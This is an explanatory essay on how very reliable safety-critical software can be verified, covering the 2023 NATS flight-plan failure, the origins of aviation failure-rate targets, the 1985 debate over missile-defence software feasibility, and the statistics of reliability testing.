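# Verifying very large safety-critical software: what can be shown, and how assurance cases are built for it

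## What safety-critical software must achieve and how reliability is stated

Safety-critical software can kill or injure people when it malfunctions. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors and keeps trains apart, and regulators in those industries often set a maximum failure rate for it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil airliners, and less than one in a trillion hours for a processor on urban trains. Engineers call reliability "ultra-high" when the required rate is below about one failure in ten million hours.

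A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can run a system long enough to see whether it meets the requirement. Its developers instead offer other reasons to trust it: expert judgment, shorter tests, redundant programs, mathematical proof, adherence to a development standard, and the service record of similar systems. Verification, in the broad sense, means gathering such evidence and deciding how much confidence it justifies.

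### Faults and failures

A fault is a mistake in a program or its design. It is always present, in every copy, but does no harm until certain inputs trigger it. A failure is an occasion when the running system does the wrong thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an error between the two, meaning a wrong value somewhere in the system's state. A fault is dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never reach the output and so never become failures.

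A fault can stay dormant for years. NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, began using a new program for converting flight plans in September 2018. By NATS's account, the program had processed over 15 million plans without causing a delay when, on 28 August 2023, it received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that combined six unusual features. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the program searched the route for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and selected Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. It then found DVL in the plan the airline had filed, but there the code referred to Devil's Lake, North Dakota. As a result, the aircraft appeared to leave the UK well before entering it. The program raised a critical error and disconnected itself.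 The backup system took over, received the same plan and did the same. Within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival, all automatic processing had stopped.

NATS found that its requirements had included logic to handle the case, but the manufacturer had inadvertently left it out of the code. The tests did not cover the combination, which NATS considered extremely difficult to predict, so the fault had been present for the 1,800 or so days before the failure. The failure took seconds and was safe, because the program shut down rather than pass bad data to controllers. Staff went on entering plans by hand, at about 60 an hour against the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, but the Civil Aviation Authority's reviewers knew of no safety incident that followed directly from the failure.

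Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and its faults behave deterministically. A program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault, and a program with no faults will never fail. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) separates the mechanism of failure from the process observed in service. The mechanism, by which a given input turns a given fault into a failure, is deterministic. The process is uncertain because inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so nobody knows when one that triggers a fault will next arrive. This uncertainty is enough to justify describing software failures with probabilities, just as for a pump or a valve.

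In the simplest case, a program handles *n* inputs an hour and fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in real use, so its failure rate is *n* × *p* failures per hour. The flight-plan system failed once in roughly 43,000 hours of service, or about two failures per 100,000 hours, though an estimate based on one failure is imprecise. Both *n* and *p* depend on the program's environment as well as the program itself. For example, *p* can change when airlines change their routes, even if the code stays the same.

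Faults also differ enormously in how often real use would trigger them. Littlewood reproduces data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. A customer with one machine would almost certainly never encounter a given one of these faults, but across 5,000 machines each would cause a failure about once a year.

### Where one in a billion comes from

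Two measures of reliability matter most. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, and it suits systems that work continuously, such as an airliner's flight controls. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a system fails when called upon, and it suits equipment that sits idle until something else goes wrong. The standard example is a reactor shutdown system. Littlewood reports that the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a pfd of one in a thousand.

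The one-in-a-thousand figure is a probability of failure per demand, while the one-in-a-billion figure is a rate per hour, so they cannot be compared directly. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, a pfd of one in a thousand would mean one missed shutdown in a thousand years on average, or about one in nine million hours. The shutdown system can have a much higher probability of failure per demand because demands are rare.

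The aircraft figure has a traceable history, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the American aviation regulator, sets out. In the 1960s the British authorities were certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated, roughly, that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems. A new design, they reasoned, should do better than that tenth, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million per hour for all systems together. Checking a total of this sort meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft at once, and that proved impractical. The authorities therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, meaning distinct ways in which its systems could bring about a fatal accident, and divided the allowance equally:

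10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The figure is an accident rate, reduced to a tenth on a rough estimate and then divided by a round 100. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and still uses it. Its written requirement is that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a failure rate of one in a billion per hour gives a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure will happen. This implies that each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, or nine hours a day, for a fleet total of 100 million hours. The requirement sounds extreme for one system over one hour, but they thought it reasonable because the system is only one of many on board. The arithmetic supports their view, since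 if all hundred failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet could expect about ten catastrophic failures in its lifetime.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993, however, that the aircraft requirement formally excluded software faults. The FAA today applies its numerical requirements only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. For complex systems, where it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, it allows development assurance instead, a disciplined process of specifying, building and checking that aims to keep mistakes out. So a manufacturer need not show that its flight-control program meets the one-in-a-billion figure. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software wherever a regulator treats the rest of the risk quantitatively. It is hard to disagree, because the ceiling of one in ten million is a sum, and nobody can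 know whether it is met if one of its terms can't be estimated.

### Why a program is not like a bridge

Engineers can certify bridges and wings without running them for a billion hours, largely because these systems behave continuously. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes with little strain, and 60 tonnes with a little more, will carry 50. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explains that continuous functions describe such systems, which hold "no hidden surprises" because a small change in input always produces a correspondingly small change in output. A few tests and some mathematics therefore cover all the cases between those tested. Dijkstra, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), gives the example of people who want to know whether a hammer suits a range of nails. They try it on the smallest and the largest, and assume it suits the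 rest.

That inference is not justified for programs, because changing a single bit, the smallest possible change, can alter the result completely. The NATS system processed millions of flight plans correctly, many of them no doubt similar to the one that stopped it, but those successes were poor evidence that it would handle that one. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that with digital systems it is usually impossible to infer acceptable behaviour in one context from failure-free operation in a similar one.

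Because software lacks continuity, it also lacks a safety margin. A bridge designer who is unsure of the load can specify more steel than the calculation requires, because extra strength moves the structure further from failure along a known scale. Software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, with no identifiable stress building up beforehand, so a software designer has no equivalent quantity to increase.

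That leaves trying every case, which soon becomes impossible because there are too many. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Each number can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ pairs, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, the speed of the machine Dijkstra considered, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but each extra bit of input doubles the work. Two 64-bit numbers make 2¹²⁸ pairs, which would take a million such processors around ten million billion years. A flight-control program has even more cases to test, because its behaviour depends on many inputs, their timing, and what the program has stored from earlier inputs, while the multiplier's result depends only on the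 two numbers it is given.

Dijkstra remarks that the multiplier will perform almost none of those multiplications in its lifetime. People still require every one to be right because they do not know in advance which few they will need. He also calculates that if a program has *N* components, each correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly *p* to the power *N*. If each of a thousand components is 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, the whole program is only about 37 per cent likely to be correct.

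The difficulty of validating software comes from complicated design, and most complicated design is now done in software. Parnas points out that discrete machines existed before computers, but they had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Computer hardware has vast numbers of states, but it consists largely of small circuits repeated many times, and a manufacturer can test the small circuit exhaustively. Software also has vast numbers of states but lacks this repetition, so it can't be tested the same way. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a purely hardware version of an equally complex function may be just as hard to validate.

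### What a reliability claim contains

The claim "this program fails less than once in a billion hours" is incomplete until several other things are settled. One is the specification, which states what the software is supposed to do. Without it, we cannot distinguish a failure from correct behaviour. The specification can also be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system follows its specification but the specification did not properly describe what the system was for.

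Another is the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Since the failure rate depends on the inputs, test results carry over to service only if the tests follow this profile. The profile can be hard to know for a new system, especially for the emergencies that matter most.

Testers also need a test oracle, a way to decide whether a test's output is correct. A second multiplier can serve as the oracle for the multiplier. For a program that controls an aircraft through an unusual combination of gusts and sensor faults, an expert may need some time to work out the correct output, and in a campaign of a million tests, every test needs such a judgment.

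Confidence in a claim is the probability that the claim is true. People often confuse it with the failure rate because both are probabilities, but the failure rate is part of what the claim states about the program, while confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a program fails once in a billion hours, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the true rate is once in 100,000 hours. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected rate is about one failure in ten million hours, which is a hundred times worse than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt.

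An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety.

### Building it, its being good enough, and knowing that it is

Disputes about critical software often conflate three questions: whether anyone can build it, whether a given program is good enough, and whether anyone can know that before the program goes into use. The answer can be yes to one and no to another. Littlewood and Strigini cite estimates for systems already in operation: about four failures per hundred million hours for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems, and, tentatively, between one per hundred million hours and one per ten million hours for some avionics software. So some teams have built very reliable programs. If those programs changed little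 over the years, they were about that reliable when they entered service, before there was an operating record to show it.

Assurance concerns what people can know on that first day. A program may be flawless, but if its makers have no good grounds for saying so, a regulator deciding whether to approve it for flight is no better off than if it were full of faults. Parnas based his verdict on the missile-defence software as much on this point as on the difficulty of building it. He concluded that nobody could ever have any confidence that the effort had succeeded.

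## Expert judgments of feasibility: the missile defence software dispute

Parnas reached that verdict while serving on a computing panel convened by the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office running the missile-defence effort. He resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985. In December the remaining members reported that the software was feasible. Neither side had a program to examine, because nobody had yet settled what the system would consist of. Both sides judged from experience with other software, which is often the only evidence available when a government must decide whether to begin a project.

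### The Fletcher study

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". A team of more than 50 scientists and engineers under James Fletcher then studied the prospects. Their unclassified summary, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), considered attacks of up to 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads, or even more. The defence would work in layers. Some weapons would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, others would attack the warheads as they coasted through space among decoys, and a last group would intercept any that re-entered the atmosphere. Software would do nearly all of the "battle management", which meant tracking all these objects, picking out the warheads, assigning weapons to them and checking for hits.

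The team wrote in the summary that the computers and software of the 1960s could not have run such a defence, but that technical progress would "in all likelihood" make the necessary command and control available. The study's separate volume on battle management was less optimistic. Its first conclusion, quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, was that specifying, writing, testing and maintaining the software would be far harder than any software task yet accomplished, civil or military. The volume also warned against designing the sensors and weapons first and adding the software afterwards.

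According to the summary, if each of three layers lets through 10 per cent of the warheads that reach it, only 0.1 per cent get through all three, or 30 out of 30,000. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a fault in battle-management software that controls all three could make them all fail together. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that if one type of component failed, other types might compensate, but nothing could compensate for a catastrophic failure of battle management.

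### Parnas's six properties

Parnas had done research on software engineering for more than 20 years, including over eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and had not objected to defence work before. He took the President's goal as the requirement and argued that, to meet it, the country would need extremely high confidence that the software would work when needed. He listed six properties of the system that were obstacles to that confidence and drew a consequence from each.

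1. **Unknown targets.** Nobody can know for certain before the battle how the enemy's warheads and decoys will behave. Programmers have to assume something about them in order to choose recognition methods, sampling intervals and noise filters. If the enemy can change those characteristics on the day, the software is likely to contain subtle but fatal errors.
2. **Unpredictable surviving hardware.** The computers, sensors and weapons form a network, and the attacker will destroy or jam parts of it. Parnas had seen software cope with partial breakdown only where designers could predict the likely failures from past experience, where those failures were rare and independent, where the system had spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of this applied.
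3. **No realistic test.** Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires extensive ground tests and then flights that closely approximate battle, and faults still turn up in combat. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions.
4. **No time for repair.** Military software becomes reliable partly because people fix it in the field. Programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A nuclear missile attack would be over too soon for any of that.
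5. **Hard deadlines.** Late answers are useless, so programmers usually build in a schedule that can handle the heaviest possible load. Here the load depends on the attack and the computing power depends on what survives, so they can't work out the worst case.
6. **Changing parts.** Each kind of sensor and weapon would have large software of its own, and their makers would go on modifying them independently for years after deployment. In Parnas's experience, difficulty grows with the size of a system, the number of parts that people can change separately, and the number of connections between them.

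### Building the system and believing in it

Parnas drew two conclusions from this list, and they need different evidence. The first was that the system could not be built. He wrote that he could not build it even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that. The second was that even if somebody built it, nobody could justifiably believe that it would work.

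His case for the first is based on experience. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing real-time program using the best methods from academic research. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. He found that the methods worked but were much easier to recommend than to apply. Designers could write complete requirements, or divide a program sensibly into parts, only when they had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like the battle-management system. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but he is extrapolating from past work, and his conclusion might not hold for a much simpler design.

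The case against trusting the software is harder to rebut. It rests mainly on the lack of a realistic test and of any chance to learn from early failures. Before the first attack, a flawless program and one with a single fatal fault would have almost the same evidence behind them, because both would have passed every peacetime test. Parnas also thought that mathematical proof could not supply the missing evidence, partly because nobody could write a specification worth proving the software against.

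How much this matters depends on how much confidence the country needs. Parnas assumed it needed a great deal, as the President's words implied. The programme office later said it had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield, and several of the replies to Parnas make more sense for a less ambitious defence.

### No limit in principle

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Statement on SDI* (1985) that no principle of computer science rules out writing 10 million correct lines of code, or any other number. He was responding to press reports of "inherent limitations" on software reliability and to another computer scientist, Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines. McCarthy pointed out that some large projects had failed and others had succeeded, including AT&T's telephone switching program,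 which had close to 50 million lines. In his view, success depended on ordinary things such as a clear plan, competent management and enough money. He suspected his colleagues of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise because they opposed the programme.

McCarthy was right that there is no such limit, but Parnas's six properties do not depend on one. A program of 100,000 lines would be just as hard to trust if nobody knew what its targets would look like and nobody could test it.

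The telephone network can also be used to argue against feasibility, because AT&T's engineers could correct its software while customers used it. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that people at the company drew opposite lessons from the network. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice president at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told a Senate hearing that comparable systems on the ground had already demonstrated most if not all of the essential features of battle management, and he named the public telephone network as the most relevant. Designers and maintainers of Bell Laboratories switching systems wrote to Congress that, despite rigorous tests, new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first joined the network, and that its software then had about one error per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would enter its first battle with some 10,000 errors. Most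 might be harmless, and Parnas gave little weight to error counts. He cared about whether any serious error remained, and he thought nobody could ever be confident of having found the last one.

In an unfinished draft of December 1985, McCarthy proposed a more useful approach, surveying earlier large systems to find out what share of their failures, delays and cost overruns came from software. He had no figures, only an impression from newspapers that hardware was nearly always to blame. From this he inferred that the programme could afford to spend much more on software if it had to. He also conceded that nobody could fully estimate feasibility until somebody proposed a definite system. His survey would have improved on the anecdotes both sides were using, but most of the systems in it would have had their faults removed during use, and a missile defence lacks that opportunity.

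Frederick Brooks told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing software engineering could not produce what the programme needed. His judgment is harder to dismiss as optimism because he also wrote that no invention in sight would do for software what the transistor had done for hardware, and that proving programs correct took so much work that people had done it for only a few substantial ones. He and Parnas held similar views of the state of their field but disagreed about this system.

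### The Eastport group's alternative design

The most substantial reply came from the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left. In its *Summer Study 1985* (1985), based on 17 days of meetings, the group accepted many of his premises. It agreed that the software would contain errors, that no breakthrough in programming would remove them, and that nobody could test the full system short of a war. It even agreed that most of the designs then on offer were infeasible. Contractors had concentrated on sensors and weapons and treated battle management as an add-on costing less than 5 per cent of the total. The group judged the resulting software too sophisticated to build and impossible to test adequately.

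The group nevertheless concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years, provided that designers chose an architecture to keep the software simple. The contractors had followed a model in the Fletcher study that gave every sensor and weapon all the information relevant to it from a global database of tracked objects. The Eastport group preferred small "battle groups" of a few satellites each. A battle group would track nearby missiles and choose its own targets, perhaps updating its data every hundredth of a second. It would send only a summary up the chain of command, where an update every second or so would be enough. Senior commanders would keep the authority to release weapons but would not direct each shot.

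Looser coordination wastes ammunition, because two satellites may fire at the same missile. From a preliminary analysis and some simulations, the group estimated that satellites choosing targets independently in the first minutes of an attack would need about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. It thought looser coordination was worth the extra shots. It reasoned that because software appeared to be a small part of the budget, designers would be tempted to save on weapons by writing cleverer programs, and the country might end up with a cheaper system that did not work.

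The greatest benefit would be in testing. The Eastport Study Group compared the defence with America's nuclear missiles, which have never all been fired at once. If missiles have hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, planners can apply that rate to a full attack, because one missile's malfunction does not normally cause another's. If battle groups were equally independent, testing a few of them would show how the whole defence would perform.

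This was the best idea on the optimists' side, because it changed the design to suit the evidence that testers could obtain. The inference has a weak point, though, because battle groups that act independently can still fail together. If 100 of them run the same program, they all contain the same faults, and a new decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. The group anticipated part of this problem and recommended that different companies supply different hardware and software. That helps only if separately written programs have different faults, and the group called for research into how often programmers make the same mistakes.

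The comparison with missiles is also weak because 16 hits in 20 is a guide to performance only under conditions like those of the tests, and in a missile attack the enemy chooses the conditions. Nobody knows the operational profile, and the enemy will try to shift it towards whatever the testers missed.

The design still needed some coordination. While warheads coasted through space, the defence would have to share out targets over large areas so that too many warheads did not descend on one place. The group admitted that this function was difficult to test directly and that confidence in it would have to come from simulation. The Office of Technology Assessment added that the analysis behind the 20 per cent figure was not available for others to check. It also noted that reliably exchanging a little tracking data takes about the same procedures as exchanging a lot, so partial coordination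 may simplify the software less than it seems.

In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz (1986), two of the group's members, replied in the journal *Science* to Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin. They complained that each critic was responding to his own concerns rather than to what the group had written. They answered Lin's objection about deterrence as the main goal by saying that the word appeared only three times in their report and that proposing national policy was not their job. That is a fair description of their brief, but it is unclear what "feasible" means in their conclusion until somebody chooses a goal. Software that must protect every city has to be close to perfect, while software that only has to make an attacker doubt his plans can be much worse.

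Both sides also attacked each other's motives. Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that none of them had built real battle-management software. But the Eastport Study Group had itself written that predictions of feasibility are fairly accurate only when the predictor has built something quite similar. Parnas had learned much the same on his Navy project. By that standard, neither Parnas nor anyone else in 1985 could predict feasibility with much accuracy.

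### The Office of Technology Assessment's study

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment, its advisory agency, to examine the whole programme, and the software in particular. The staff worked with an advisory panel that included both Parnas and Seitz. In January 1987 they held a workshop with people who had built large systems, including telephone switches, operating systems and Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence. They studied the published arguments and compared the proposed system with systems that people already trusted. They could not run experiments on the software because it did not exist. The public version of their study appeared in May 1988.

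Its seventh finding was that there would be a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first, and presumably only, time the system was used in a real war. The staff defined catastrophic failure as a drop to 10 per cent or less of expected performance, so a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. They acknowledged that the threshold was arbitrary. It is also lenient, since a defence that stopped 2,000 and let 8,000 through would not count as a catastrophic failure. The staff also thought the software might never pass the more realistic peacetime tests.

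To explain why people trust some complex software, the Office of Technology Assessment listed seven characteristics and checked three systems against them.

| Reason for confidence | Telephone network | Safeguard | Proposed missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hard use in practice | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions that designers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
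| Requirements that rarely change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar earlier systems that engineers understood | Yes | Yes | No |
| A design that is simple for its task | Yes | Unclear | Not yet known |
| Tight control of the development work | Yes | Yes | Not yet known |

Safeguard was the earlier system most similar to the new defence. Its engineers were extending a line of air and missile defences that went back to the anti-aircraft gun directors of the Second World War, and each system differed only a little from the one before. The new defence could build on that work for the last stage of an attack, but nobody had experience of attacking missiles during launch. Its requirements would also keep changing, partly at the enemy's pace, because every new Soviet countermeasure might force a change to the software. After each change, the system would have to pass its tests again.

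The table strongly supports the claim that the usual grounds for trust were missing, but gives weaker support to the finding that failure was significantly probable. Parnas's essays likewise gave better reasons for not believing in the system than for expecting it to fail. The staff drew their list from systems that people had come to trust, and did not count how many systems without these advantages had still worked the first time. They also gave no figure for the probability of failure, describing it only as large enough to take seriously.

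The same facts could also support either side. On an early attempt to launch the space shuttle, a backup flight program failed to synchronise with the four main computers about 20 minutes before lift-off, and NASA postponed the flight for a day. The Office of Technology Assessment presented this as a failure caused by the attempt to make software tolerate faults. The Eastport group had cited the shuttle as a success, because its software errors delayed launches but never affected the critical code for ascent and descent. Both were right about the shuttle, but a missile defence can't postpone its response to an attack for a day.

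The programme office relied heavily on simulation. By June 1987 it had committed about $276 million to battle management, with about 28 per cent for simulations and the technology to run them, 1 per cent for fault tolerance and 1 per cent for new software engineering methods. Simulation can reveal many faults, but engineers normally validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with real events. Nobody had data from a nuclear attack on a missile defence, and the simulated enemy could use only the tricks that the simulator's programmers had thought of.

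Officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They added that the armed forces had deployed earlier systems without a complete test, including the Minuteman nuclear missile and Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system. This was a serious objection to the critics' standard, because requiring a complete realistic test before deployment would also have ruled out the US nuclear deterrent, which the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged had never had an operational test.

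But the precedents show only that governments accept systems that have not been fully tested, and officials needed evidence that such systems work. Minuteman missiles fly separately, so the Eastport group's inference from a sample applies to them far better than to a defence whose parts have to coordinate. Aegis had been used only in tests and simulations, and the staff did not consider its success fully determined.

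Deterrence gives officials a better argument. Soviet planners could not be sure that the defence would fail, so even doubtful software might discourage an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that a president and Congress might reasonably settle for software that had passed every peacetime test, at least for a modest first system whose failure would change little. If deterrence then succeeded, nobody would find out whether the software worked. The argument reduces how much confidence in the software the country needs, but it gives no further reason to believe the software would work. The Office's staff doubted that the United States would want to rest a major change of strategy on such a system.

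### What happened afterwards

The United States never built the disputed missile defence system, and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993. The feasibility of its software was therefore never tested directly, and the only evidence comes from smaller systems.

The best known case came on 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery there had failed to engage it. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer converted time. The computer counted tenths of a second but stored a slightly wrong value for one tenth, so the error grew for as long as the system stayed on. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for a Scud nearly 700 metres from the right place. The Army had expected to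 use Patriot against aircraft and to run it for a few hours at a time, but the Dhahran battery had been on for more than 100 hours.

This is the kind of failure Parnas described, in which an assumption built into the software stopped being true in a real war. It also supports what he wrote about repair. The Army had learned from Israeli data two weeks earlier that accuracy declined after eight hours of continuous running, and programmers had corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late. The correction still helped the other batteries because the war lasted weeks, but it would have come too late to help anyone in a nuclear attack. We cannot infer from one fault in one system how probable a catastrophic failure of a much larger system would have been.

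The current American homeland defence, which fires interceptors from Alaska and California at warheads in space, has a longer test record. Between 1999 and the end of 2023 it hit its target in a little over half of its intercept tests. Most of the failures had hardware causes, which fits McCarthy's impression that hardware goes wrong more often than software. But each test uses only one or two interceptors against a target whose launch the testers have arranged. The tests therefore provide much less evidence about software that has to sort thousands of objects and assign weapons while under attack than about the interceptor itself.

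In January 2025 President Trump took up that larger task again by ordering a new national missile defence, since named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit that can strike missiles during launch. Its designers have decades of experience with interceptors and large satellite networks, and far faster computers than existed in 1985, which make the real-time deadlines easier to meet. They can test each part, and perhaps small groups of parts as the Eastport group proposed. They still cannot stage a full attack by an enemy who is free to choose new decoys, so experts judging whether the whole system will work the first time have to extrapolate, much as Parnas and his opponents did.

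## Statistical testing and the failure rates it can support

Assessors can run a program on the kinds of input it will receive in service and count the failures. This is the most direct evidence of its failure rate, and they can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much testing a claimed rate requires. The requirement can be a few thousand tests for a reactor shutdown system, but it is several billion hours for an airliner's flight controls.

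### How many tests a claim needs

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli assume that a program has the same chance *p* of failing on every input, regardless of what it has done before. It then handles one input correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* inputs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is about e^(−*np*). If the program receives *K* inputs an hour, it runs for *t* hours without failing with probability about e^(−*Kpt*).

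Now suppose the program has passed *n* tests without a failure, and its developers want to claim that *p* is below some limit *p*₀. If *p* were really *p*₀ or higher, the program would have had at most a (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ chance of passing them all. For 99 per cent confidence, the developers need enough tests to push that chance down to 1 per cent:

(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ = 0.01, so *n* ≈ 4.6 ÷ *p*₀,

where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. For a pfd of one in a thousand, the exact answer is 4,603 tests.

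Strictly, this shows only that a bad program would rarely pass. To conclude that this program is 99 per cent likely to be good, an assessor also needs a prior, which is his belief about *p* before the tests. If he considered every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely, he needs 4,602 tests, the figure Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The two approaches differ by only one test here, but the choice of prior matters a great deal for stronger claims.

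| Claim, at 99 per cent confidence | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| pfd below one in a thousand | 4,600 demands |
| pfd below one in 10,000 | 46,000 demands |
| pfd below one in a million | 4.6 million demands |
| Less than one failure in 10,000 hours | 46,000 hours (5 years) |
| Less than one failure in 10 million hours | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| Less than one failure in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

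The amount of testing needed depends much less on the confidence level than on the failure rate claimed. Accepting 95 per cent confidence replaces the 4.6 with 3.0 and reduces the testing by about a third, whereas claiming a failure rate ten times lower always requires ten times as much testing. The table also rests on the assumptions that the tests follow the operational profile and that the oracle detects every failure.

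Testing can support the failure rates at the top of the table, as the Sizewell B reactor shows. Bishop and colleagues say the reactor's protection software was originally required to have a pfd of one in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that one in a thousand would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on evidence about its code and how it was produced, and statistical testing came only after they had licensed the reactor. Accounts of that testing differ. Littlewood mentions a test of 46,000 demands, enough to support one in 10,000, while Bishop and colleagues, who include Littlewood, say the testing supported one in a thousand.

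### Running copies until they fail

Manufacturers of physical parts have long measured reliability by life testing, in which they run specimens under realistic conditions and record when each fails. Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testing several copies at once shortens the expected wait for a failure in proportion to the number of copies.

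| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 1 billion hours (114,000 years) |
| 100 | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 1 million hours (114 years) |

Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even the 114-year test in the last row gives only weak evidence, because it stops at the first failure. If the testers set their pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5 per cent of the time, a system ten times worse than required would pass more often than not. Cutting the risk of passing such a system to about 1 per cent means waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

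### How long a clean record is likely to last

An operator may be less interested in *p* than in how much longer the program will run. Littlewood and Strigini answered this for a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, starting from an assessor who has no idea of its failure rate and gives every possible rate the same weight. The chance of a clean run of *t*₀ hours falls off as e^(−rate × *t*₀), so after the test the assessor gives high rates much less weight than low ones. Averaging the chance of surviving a further *t* hours over these new weights gives

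*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion hours of operation without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that total ignorance is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how a program was built. So they asked what an assessor would have to believe before a failure-free test of 1,000 hours to conclude afterwards that the program had an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor gives the program a 45.8 per cent chance before the test and a 50 per cent chance after it. The assessor therefore held nearly all of the final belief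 before the test, and the other priors that meet the condition are no better.

### Reliability growth models

Most programs fail during testing, and their developers fix them and keep testing. Reliability growth models are meant to estimate the latest version's reliability from this history, without testing that version from scratch. The modeller records how long the program ran before each failure and fits a curve to the improvement.

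Littlewood and Strigini considered these models accurate in many cases, provided that the tests resemble real use and that the modeller checks earlier predictions against what happened next. The trouble is that improvement slows down. Their data from the testing of a command and control system show the pattern:

| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Ratio |
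|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the running time increased almost 12-fold, but the reliability increased less than 4-fold. Littlewood found that reliability growth slowed in the same way in every set of failure data his research centre had analysed.

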